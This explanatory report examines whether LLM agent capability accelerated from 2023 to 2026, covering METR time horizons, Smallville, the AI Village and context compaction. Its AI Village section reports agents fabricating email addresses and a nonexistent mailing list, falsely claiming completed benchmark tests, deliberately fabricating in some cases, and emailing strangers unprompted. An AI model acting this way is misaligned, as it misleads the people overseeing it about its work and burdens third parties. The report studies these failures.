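# Autonomous AI agents from 2023 to 2026: accelerating progress or a set of narrow gains?

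## What the question asks and what would count as acceleration

A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, sees the result and continues without a person prompting each step, whereas a chatbot answers and then waits. An agent repairing a faulty program opens the files, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the error message and changes something else, perhaps a few hundred times. In 2023 the best-known agents were the residents of Smallville, a simulated town, and programs such as Auto-GPT that worked through to-do lists in a loop. By 2026 agents were porting large codebases, running small shops and doing research tasks inside AI companies.

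Nearly everyone agrees that the later agents are better, but people disagree about whether progress has sped up, continued at much the same pace, or come mostly in a few kinds of work such as programming. They often mean different things by "accelerating", so some of the disagreement disappears once the terms are defined.

### The loop, the context window and external memory

For a long time the word "agent" had no settled meaning. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is anything the model can ask for by name, such as a command line, a web search or a database query. The model cannot run any of these itself. It only produces text, and the software around it, which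 developers call the harness or scaffold, does the rest. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness puts together a text with the instructions, the goal and a description of each tool, and sends it to the model.
2. The model writes a continuation that includes a request for an action, for instance to run the tests.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the output to the end of the text.
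4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which asks for the next action.

The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished, time or money runs out, or a person steps in. In a diagram of the same loop by Solomon Hykes, which Willison (2025) had posted that June, only a dotted arrow connects the human to the model.

The model keeps nothing between calls, so its only information about the job so far is the record that the harness resends. That record must fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at one time. When a long job outgrows the window, the harness has to cut or summarise the older steps. The usual remedy is external memory, meaning notes, summaries or a database outside the context window, from which the agent fetches what it needs. Willison regards the earlier steps in the record as short-term memory and thinks an extra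 set of tools is the most promising route to long-term memory.

An agent's memory depends partly on the model and partly on the software around it, called the harness. When an agent loses track of a customer's name, the model may have overlooked the name in its context window, or the harness may have dropped it when summarising earlier text. A user sees the same failure in both cases, and fixing the harness can make an unchanged model appear to have improved.

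### Coherence, memory and autonomy

Multi-turn coherence means keeping to the same facts, goals and commitments over many steps or exchanges. Memory is narrower and means only that earlier information is still available when the agent needs it. An agent can remember without being coherent, for example by looking up its own note of the price it promised a customer and then charging a different one.

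Memory is easier to test than coherence. An evaluator plants a fact early, lets the agent work until the fact has dropped out of the context window, and then asks for it. To test coherence, the evaluator has to judge the whole run, including how often the agent contradicts an earlier commitment, whether it is still pursuing the original goal at the end, and how quickly its results get worse as the steps add up. A task's length alone is little evidence of coherence. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems. It counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already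 failed. METR's tasks still leave out one kind of coherence, because none of them involves repeated exchanges with a human, as METR (2026) acknowledges in Thomas Kwa's note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*.

Autonomy is how much an agent gets done between human interventions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports several measures of it for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One is the length of a turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Another measure is the number of interventions per session, which fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's staff between August and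 December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Interventions and success rate together fit the definition better than turn length does, because a faster model would count as less autonomous by turn length just for finishing the same work sooner. Turn length also rose smoothly across model releases, whereas a gain in ability alone should have produced a jump at each launch. Anthropic suggests that users were coming to trust the product with bigger jobs. More interruptions don't necessarily mean less autonomy, either. Experienced users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but they interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch and step in instead of checking each action beforehand.

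In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues instead score the code that runs an agent on its possible impact and the human oversight it provides. This avoids the expense of running the agent, but it measures what the code allows the agent to do, not what the agent can accomplish.

### What counts as acceleration

Three claims about agents often travel together:

1. Agents can do more than they could before.
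2. Agents improve at a constant exponential rate. Some measure of their ability doubles every so many months, and the number of months stays the same.
3. The rate itself has risen, so that a doubling now takes fewer months than it used to.

In this report, acceleration means that the rate of progress has risen. Comparing one agent from 2023 with one from 2026 can show only that agents do more, because two points always lie on a straight line. Detecting a change in the rate takes at least three measurements on the same scale, and in practice many more.

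Whether progress counts as acceleration can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose that in month 0 an agent can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every seven months. After *t* months the length is 2^(*t*/7) hours. The table compares this steady case with one in which the doubling time drops to four months from month 14 onward.

| Month | Steady: task length (hours) | Steady: hours gained since last row | Steady: doublings so far | Faster from month 14: task length (hours) | Faster from month 14: doublings so far |
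|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 13.5 | 3.75 |
| 28 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 45.3 | 5.5 |

In the steady case the agent gains one hour, then two, then four, then eight. On an ordinary axis this is a steepening curve, which looks like accelerating progress. On a logarithmic axis it is a straight line, because the axis plots doublings and these rise by one per row. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in an article carried by The Indian Express that her colleagues had not expected "such a straight line" in their chart of task lengths. That chart's axis is logarithmic, so the straight line represents exponential growth. In the faster case even the logarithmic plot bends upward, as the pace rises from one doubling every seven months to one every four. Doublings then come 1.75 times as often, and task length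 grows by a factor of 8 a year instead of about 3.3.

Someone who cares about hours of human work could fairly measure progress in hours and call the steady case acceleration, as long as they state the scale. But that usage makes every exponential trend an acceleration, so the word no longer distinguishes people who think the old trend continues from people who think something has changed.

The numbers in the example are close to real ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, had doubled every seven months since 2019, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, claims that the growth rate rose from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, which would cut the doubling time from 7.6 months to about 3.6. The post also predicts a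 return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

Acceleration can be hard to see on a logarithmic chart. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd plots the combined revenue of leading AI companies on such a chart, and the line looks nearly straight, even though revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualised 8 in the first months of 2026. Todd attributes the acceleration mostly to Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's. A total can therefore accelerate even if none of its parts does, and the same could happen to a total of everything agents do if a fast-improving kind of work, such as programming, makes up more and more of it.

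Fitting rival curves to the earlier models and checking which best predicts the later ones is a better test than judging the trend by eye. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this with eight curves and four measures of capability. It uses the logarithm of METR's time horizon so that constant exponential growth would appear as a straight line. On three of the four measures, the best fit was not a single straight line from 2023 onward but a pair of lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast.

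The two straight lines in that result describe a pace that increased once, around 2024, and has been constant since. But several continuously steepening curves fit almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The evidence is therefore stronger that progress sped up than that it is still speeding up, and only continued acceleration would suggest that progress is causing further progress.

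The result for any one of the newest models is too uncertain to settle the question. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans nearly four doublings, while the two cases in the table differ by one and a half doublings after more than a year at the faster pace.

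### Why the gains might be narrow

Progress can be both accelerating and narrow. A gain is narrow if it holds for some kinds of task but carries over weakly to others. The most important division here is between verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly, and open-ended work, where success is a matter of judgement or takes months to show. Agents could be improving faster and faster at verifiable tasks while improving slowly at open-ended work.

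One reason to expect some narrowness is how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program grades each attempt (by running tests on code, or comparing a number with the known solution), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that whatever led to a pass becomes more likely. Grading costs almost nothing, so a company can repeat it on an enormous scale. Nobody can grade the choice of a research direction that way. Tasks that a program can grade are good for benchmarks as well as for training. Kwa observes in his note for METR that anything a computer can grade can become a training environment, and that it is hard to build gradable tasks that do not overestimate real-world performance at all.

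The gap between passing a check and doing useful work can be large. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' repairs that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs.

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics. The measure that did not accelerate was WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, even though a computer scores WeirdML too. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, but if the result holds, automatic scoring is not enough to produce a speed-up, which may be confined to the kind of set-up that companies have trained on.

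However, agents can be much worse at one kind of work than another and still improve at the same rate in both. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, though from very different starting points. For work that involves looking at a screen and operating it, Kwa gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At one doubling every seven months, that gap amounts to a delay of three to four years. If screen work improves at the same rate, the gains there are only delayed. The stronger claim of narrowness is that open-ended work improves more slowly, and supporting it requires measuring such work repeatedly over time.

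The latest findings mostly concern levels of capability. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities kept improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new evaluations the models designed were useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

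Two weeks earlier the same organisation had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks, but cautioned that an index of easily verified tasks may overstate the real improvement. The two findings are compatible.

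### What changes between a 2023 agent and a 2026 agent

Comparing agents built three years apart rarely isolates the effect of the model. The later agent usually also has a better harness, with more tools and some form of external memory, and a much larger compute budget. It is often tested on a different task, because the old one has become too easy to be worth running.

Spending alone can raise an agent's score substantially. Tom Cunningham's note *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026) recommends thinking of the score as a curve that rises with expenditure. It cites AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, whose accuracy rose from near zero on a single try to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million, with no change to the model. Retries help most where a computer can pick out the right answer. Where it can't, the usual ways of choosing among attempts stop helping much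 after several hundred, according to research the note cites. Verifiable answers therefore help agents both in training and when they run.

Budget explains only part of the gains. Cunningham also cites McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer generations of models improved mainly in reliability and the range of tasks they could do, and less in efficiency. To separate the causes, an evaluator would run the old model in the new harness and the new model in the old one, on the same tasks and with the same budget. Without that comparison, a difference between 2023 and 2026 can be attributed only to the whole system, and any estimate of the model's share is a guess.

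## Agents living together: Smallville in 2023 and the AI Village since 2025

In both Smallville and the AI Village, people watched groups of language-model agents live together. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated 25 Smallville townspeople for two days of game time. Since April 2025, AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI can do, has run the AI Village, where agents have their own computers and access to the real internet. Both groups of agents organised a party, but the model, the harness and the task all changed between the two projects, which limits what a before-and-after comparison can show.

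### How a Smallville resident remembered and acted

The model behind Smallville was GPT-3.5-turbo, a version of ChatGPT. Its context window was too small for a townsperson's full history, and even a history that fitted could distract it. Summarising everything made the answers bland. When someone asked Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, what she was passionate about, a summary of her whole life produced remarks about collaborations and cleanliness. Park and colleagues therefore kept the complete record outside the window and fetched only the parts that suited the moment. (Words such as "remember" and "decide" are shorthand for what the software produces, a caution they attach to their own descriptions.)

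The example of Klaus Mueller, a student writing a paper on gentrification, shows how an agent gets from an observation to an action. At each time step, the game server sends his agent whatever is within visual range. The harness stores each event as a sentence, for instance that Klaus is reading a book on gentrification, in a list called the memory stream, and records when the entry was created and last retrieved. It also prompts the model to rate the event's importance from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up). The model rated tidying a room 2 and asking out a crush 8.

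When Klaus has to answer a question or choose what to do, the harness scores every memory in the stream:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. Importance is the model's earlier rating. To calculate relevance, the harness converts the memory and the current situation into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It rescales each of the three scores to run from 0 to 1 across the memory stream, then adds them, each with a weight of 1. The top-scoring memories that fit in the context window go into the prompt.

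The rescaling matters more than it appears to in the formula. A memory left untouched for 48 hours still has a raw recency of 0.79, so over two game days the raw values hardly differ, and only the rescaling spreads them from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a breakfast an hour ago might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, while yesterday's talk about research with a fellow student, Maria Lopez, scores 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.0, so the talk ranks higher although it is older.

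The agents still drew conclusions poorly from raw observations alone. When asked to pick one person to spend an hour with, Klaus chose Wolfgang, the dorm neighbour he passed most often but barely knew. The remedy was a step called reflection, which ran whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, about two or three times a day. The harness showed the model the latest 100 memories and asked for three high-level questions that those memories could answer. It used each question to retrieve more memories, then asked the model for insights that cited the supporting records by number. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The harness added these insights to the memory stream, where later reflections could build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who was also working on research.

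Planning kept an agent's actions consistent over time. If the model had only Klaus's background and the time of day, it sent him to lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1. So each morning the harness had the model plan the day in five to eight chunks, then divide those into hours and finally into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. One entry for Klaus was to read and take notes at his dorm desk for 180 minutes from 9 am. The harness also stored the plan in the memory stream. To carry out an entry, the harness had the model choose a building, then a room, then an object, and ordinary game software walked the figure there.

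At each step the model also chose whether the agent should continue with its plan or react to what it had just seen. When John Lin saw his son Eddy walking in the garden, the harness retrieved the facts that Eddy was composing music for a class and liked to walk while he thought about it. The model proposed that John ask about the piece, and the harness rewrote the rest of John's plan and generated their conversation.

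A good deal of the coherence therefore came from the harness. GPT-3.5-turbo left to itself couldn't get Klaus through lunchtime.

### What the raters judged

After the two game days, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories, their plans, how they would react to surprises, and their views of other people. Each of 100 raters then watched a replay of one agent's life, with access to its memory stream, and ranked five sets of answers by believability. Four sets came from versions of the architecture with different amounts of it switched off. A crowdworker who had watched the same replay wrote the fifth in the agent's voice. TrueSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, turned the rankings into scores.

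| Who answered | TrueSkill rating | Share of comparisons the full version would win |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 | – |
| Without reflection | 26.88 | 69% |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 | 76% |
| Human crowdworker | 22.95 | 88% |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 93% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes TrueSkill's default settings. It is easier to interpret than the paper's effect size, which puts the full version about eight standard deviations above the version with no memory. TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more comparisons are made, so an effect size based on it grows with the amount of data. Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory.

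These ablations (tests that remove one part at a time) are good evidence about interview answers but weak evidence about coherence over time. All four versions answered from memories that the full architecture had collected. Park and colleagues plausibly argue that this makes the measured differences conservative, because an agent missing a component would have behaved worse over the two days. But the experiment never followed an agent without planning through a whole day, so the triple lunch remains an anecdote. They also removed planning only from agents that had already lost reflection, so the 1.24 points between those two rows may not be what planning adds to a complete agent.

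Raters found three of the four versions more believable than the crowdworkers, whom the researchers meant as a check on basic competence, not as the best that people can do. A rater could mark an answer down for contradicting the memory stream, but no answer had to accomplish anything, so an agent that forgets a party because it is busy painting would still be believable.

### Two days in the town

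The researchers planted two pieces of news at the start: Isabella meant to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café, and another resident, Sam Moore, was running for mayor. By the end, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers traced every agent's claim to know the news to a conversation in its memory stream. The share of the 300 possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from 16.7% to 74%. Only six of the agents' 453 answers about acquaintances were hallucinations.

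Isabella invited guests and decorated the café with Maria's help. Maria, who had a crush on Klaus according to her description, invited him. Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party came. Of the other seven, three said they had conflicting commitments. When interviewed, the remaining four expressed interest in the party, but they had made no plan to go.

The agents made several kinds of error. Sometimes they failed to retrieve relevant memories. Rajiv Patel had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely, and Tom Moreno remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party. Some agents embellished. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, though nobody had told her this, and Yuriko said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*. As agents learned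 of more places, some began having lunch in the bar. Others walked into shops after closing time, or into an occupied one-person bathroom because they assumed it held several people, as dorm bathrooms usually do.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training that makes chatbots polite had also made the town's agents too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her, and by the end she was claiming an interest in English literature that she had picked up from other agents' suggestions. This was a failure of multi-turn coherence, even though her memory worked. It is also a reason to distrust such towns as models of human society, because agents that rarely refuse will make cooperation look easy.

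A sceptic could add that language models are trained on many accounts of Valentine's parties, so text prediction should produce something close to a typical one. The traced conversations show that the agents didn't just guess there was a party, but they can't show whether the agents would behave the same way in a situation with no familiar script. The paper also reports only one run of two simulated days, and even that took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars.

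### The AI Village and a party in a park

In the AI Village, each agent has a Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a group chat with the others. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, as of June 2026 more than 15 agents run for four hours every weekday, usually with a new goal each Monday. The project started with four agents running for two hours a day. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* gives the figures as 27 agents and eight hours a day.

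The Village's harness is simpler than Smallville's. The prompt holds instructions, the agent's own notes and the most recent events, and the model does its own planning. Park and colleagues had expected memory, planning and reflection to remain the basic parts of an agent as models improved, but in the Village only memory is still a separate component. Smallville stored everything and chose what to read, while a Village agent keeps only the notes it chooses to write. About every 40 actions, the harness encourages the agent to update its notes, then starts it on a fresh context with them. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to condense them.

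This changes where memory fails. Rajiv's memory of the election was still in the stream when retrieval missed it, but a fact that a Village agent leaves out of its memory is lost unless the agent searches the Village's history or another agent mentions it. Binksmith says an agent will sometimes stop recording that it has a Twitter account and never tweet again.

The AI Village held its counterpart to Isabella's party on 18 June 2025. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents first wanted to write an interactive story. Staff hinted that this was a little modest for frontier models, so the agents added an event for 100 people, an idea suggested on Twitter. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 organised it, and Claude Opus 4 joined later.

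The agents struggled to find a venue. In 26 days they sent eight emails to venues, and o3, which was responsible for the search, sent one of them. A venue that negotiated wanted $7,500, and o3 had made up the budget. The agents then decided to telephone a library, although they could not speak. A viewer in the chat offered to make the call and pointed out that they could book online. On day 20 the staff told them to drop the search and pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

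Next o3 mentioned a mailing list of 93 people, which had never existed. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All the agents then searched for the contacts for four days, although several people repeatedly told them that there were none. In the end 23 people came to the park. A volunteer who had answered one of Sonnet's tweets read out the slides, and the audience voted on how the story should continue.

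| | Smallville party | Dolores Park event |
|---|---|---|
| Guests | Other agents running on the same model | Members of the public |
| Origin of the idea | Researchers planted it | Agents chose it after a nudge from staff and Twitter |
| Place | A café that was already part of the game | A park, after staff ended the venue search |
| Length | Two game days | Several weeks, two hours a day |
| Turnout | 5 of 12 who had heard of it | 23, against a target of 100 |
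| Human help during the run | None | Viewers, staff and a human host |

The two events can be compared by the problems each group of agents faced, but not by turnout, because five agents following a plan have little in common with 23 people giving up an evening. In Smallville, agents only had to remember an invitation and add it to their plans. The Village agents also needed a website, a sign-up form and strangers willing to come. They managed all three, and Sonnet even fixed the form after someone reported that it was broken. But they made no progress on finding a venue until people helped.

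The agents were agreeable in both settings. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky attributes the spread of the contact list to sycophantic agreement and says it took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. Park and colleagues had warned that a crafted conversation might convince an agent of a past event that never happened, and in the Village the agents did this to each other by accident. Smallville's check for hallucinations would also have missed the false belief, because it tested whether an agent could trace a belief to something another agent had told it, and each of the agents working with o3 could do so.

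Without a run that swaps the models between the two harnesses, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the newer models rather than the newer set-up. Park and colleagues proposed varying the model as future work.

### How much people helped

In the Village's first months, anyone watching could write in the chat. Viewers helped agents get unstuck, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith says the early agents needed viewers' help to make progress. Staff closed the chat to viewers in summer 2025, and by June 2026 they were sending a message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week.

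Part of the drop in interventions was due to a staff decision, so what the agents did afterwards is better evidence of a gain in autonomy. With the chat closed to viewers, they recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, and one agent's newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week. Tekofsky calls such results almost fully autonomous but acknowledges that Village viewers were often the audience and customers. An agent without a following might have done much worse.

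After the agents bothered strangers with unwanted email, staff also took back some control by requiring approval before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people. The count of one to four weekly messages does not include these decisions.

### False reports, lost goals and duplicated work

Agents in the Village often made false reports. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them containing errors or fabrications. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up the other addresses. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed over 50 benchmark tests after doing a fraction of them. Tekofsky and her colleagues reviewed 109,000 summaries of the models' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed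 an intention to fabricate something and then did so. Most false reports seem to have been unintentional. The model o3, for example, would fill a gap with plausible placeholder data and later, because of a memory failure, treat it as real.

The agents also lost track of their goals. Both o3 and GPT-5 neglected their assignments for weeks to work on spreadsheets. During a debate tournament in September 2025, the agents stopped debating to document supposed software bugs, despite repeated instructions to return. The experiment that drew 39 participants needed 126, and the agents found out afterwards that they had never built in the conditions they meant to compare. These last details come from a timeline on AI Digest's website. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the timeline's summaries, which carry a warning that they may be inaccurate, though Tekofsky confirms that the experiment had no control condition.

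Sharing a chat also led agents to do each other's work. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an account of one confusing day in the Village, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned in the chat at 10:29 that a reader had commented on its blog. Twelve minutes later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer the comment on its own blog, and wrongly said it had mentioned the comment earlier. It couldn't find the comment, and at 10:54 declared its "fourth false completion". In a milder case, Sonnet 3.7 was recruiting a host for the Dolores Park event through Twitter while Opus 4 emailed two people who agreed to host it.

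In the few trials where the staff gave a Village goal to a single agent, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. But in a contest to play as many games as possible, agents scored higher than they would have alone because they copied each other's choice of game. By 2026 the staff usually kept the strongest models in a separate chat room.

### Newer models and the second fundraiser

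Newer agents did clearly better during 2025. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's tendency to abandon goals or invent resources. Gemini 2.5 Pro had believed for two weeks that it was trapped when it was actually misclicking, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going through setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 finished 15 matches in a chess tournament and built 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet 3.7 completed eight of each.

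These comparisons are cleaner than any between Smallville and the Village, since the models worked on the same goals in nearly the same harness. Staff also ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 for four months in a harness based on Claude Code, and Binksmith reports no major difference in competence. The check was informal, but it makes the Village harness less likely to have been limiting the model. The counts measure output and are weak evidence of quality. In the chess tournament, for example, the only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish, a chess program, pick their moves. The Village also has only one running copy of each model, with one accumulated set of notes, and a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro might never have come to think it was trapped. Tekofsky therefore treats the Village as proof that certain behaviours can occur and advises caution about generalising from it.

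*AI agents raised $2,000 for EA charities* reports that four Village agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium in 2025. When the Village repeated the goal in 2026, newer models ran for a similar number of hours and raised $510, according to Tekofsky (2026) in *More capable AI, less money raised*. They produced more than their predecessors, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. Tekofsky attributes the smaller sum mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, but by 2026 they could no longer join the chat and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The 2025 total is also a doubtful measure of ability, since the post on that fundraiser raises the question of how much people gave out of pity.

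So the drop from $1,984 to $510 is poor evidence that agents got worse. The agents' choice of audience is harder to excuse, because they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. GPT-5.4 gathered barely ten followers on Twitter, where Sonnet 3.7 had found hundreds, and spent time repeatedly searching the Village's history. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Gemini 3.1 had sensibly noted which threads to avoid because agents were only talking to themselves there. When it shortened its notes, it turned this reminder into a warning of "context collapse within the simulation". The rules may explain part of the misdirected effort. By June 2026 agents needed permission to approach people but not other AIs. If that rule already applied during the fundraiser, it made it easier for agents to reach other AIs than the people who were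 more likely to donate.

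## Memory and coherence in long conversations

An agent can lose facts when its record outgrows its context window, as the AI Village agents did when they left something out of their notes. Accuracy can also fall even when the record fits, a problem researchers call context rot. *Slipstream* (2026) cites research in which accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the context grew, although all the relevant information was still there.

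### Retrieval, compaction and notes

Suppose an agent is organising a dinner for 40 people and reads in an early email that a guest called Tomas is allergic to nuts. Several hundred steps later, the agent has to choose a dessert, but the email has long since left its context window. Three methods could give the agent that information again, and each can fail.

Retrieval, the method behind Smallville's memory stream, deletes nothing, but it can miss relevant details. A search for dessert suppliers returns emails about cakes and prices, but it may rank an email about Tomas's train times too low to fetch, even if the last line mentions nuts.

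Compaction replaces the older part of the record with a summary written by a model. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this as they approach the limit, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). A summary of the dinner might read: venue booked, budget £2,000, main course agreed, dessert still to order. All of that is true, but the summary omits the allergy because it hadn't mattered to any step so far, so the agent orders an almond cake.

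Notes like those of the Village agents depend on the agent recognising, when it writes them, what will matter later. If it was choosing the main course when it read the email, it might write "no nuts in the main course". That note would be correct, but an agent relying on it later could still choose a dessert with nuts.

The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two common rules. If the harness compacts only when the context window is nearly full, the model works for many steps with outdated and mistaken text in its context. Compacting at fixed intervals can interrupt a subtask and erase information the model still needs. *CompactionRL* (2026) reduces the second problem by keeping the last few steps word for word after the summary.

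A long job goes through several compactions. *RECAP* (2026) describes how each new summary covers the previous summary plus whatever has happened since. If a detail such as a user's allergy had a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of surviving five.

An agent can also mistake a guess in a summary for an established fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most call for decisions and next steps. The model writing the summary may then invent a plan, which the agent can't later distinguish from something it had established. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the full history while it is still available and removing anything the history doesn't support.

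### What survives a summary

A November 2026 benchmark, *CompAct-Bench*, measures how much compaction reduces an agent's success rate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had one of 12 models shrink the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished 68.5% of the tasks with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12 models, and 56.7% on average across all 12.

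The averages for web search and software repair moved in opposite directions:

| Point of interruption | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, no summary, changed files kept | Coding, no summary, files reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A web-search agent keeps its findings only in its history, so a later cut destroys more of them. A software-repair agent also changes files, which survive the cut. It still finished 71.9% of the coding tasks when it resumed from the last interruption point without a summary, and summaries brought no benefit at the first interruption point. The project's files therefore work as external memory that nobody had to design. This may be one reason long jobs have suited programming agents better than agents whose work leaves no such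 record.

Chen and colleagues found that runs went wrong in two main ways. When the summary left something out, the agent repeated work until it ran out of permitted actions. When the summary presented tentative evidence as settled, the agent tended to stop early with a wrong answer.

The 56.7% figure is better for comparing summaries than for estimating how often compaction makes a real task fail. Cutting a history to a tenth of its length is severe, and the coding histories averaged only 8,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read), far fewer than a current agent can hold before it needs to compact. The continuation also got no more actions than the original run had left, so a run that took a small detour could count as a failure even if the summary was good.

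### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model can lose track of a conversation even when all of it is still in the context window. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi et al., 2025) demonstrated this by splitting complete instructions across several messages. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know how long it will take to reach 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages supply the hourly rate, the target and finally the melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours, and then has to correct that to five when it learns about the melting.

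The study split 600 instructions into pieces, covering Python functions, database queries, commands to other software, maths, table captions and document summaries. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the models received the same instructions whole. When the models received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their score on the whole instructions, so rewording explains little of the loss.

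Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each condition, which let them separate the loss of aptitude from the rise in unreliability. They define aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, roughly what the model achieves in a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For a given instruction, good and bad runs in the split condition scored about 50 points apart. The models could usually still do the task, but their success in any one run depended heavily on chance.

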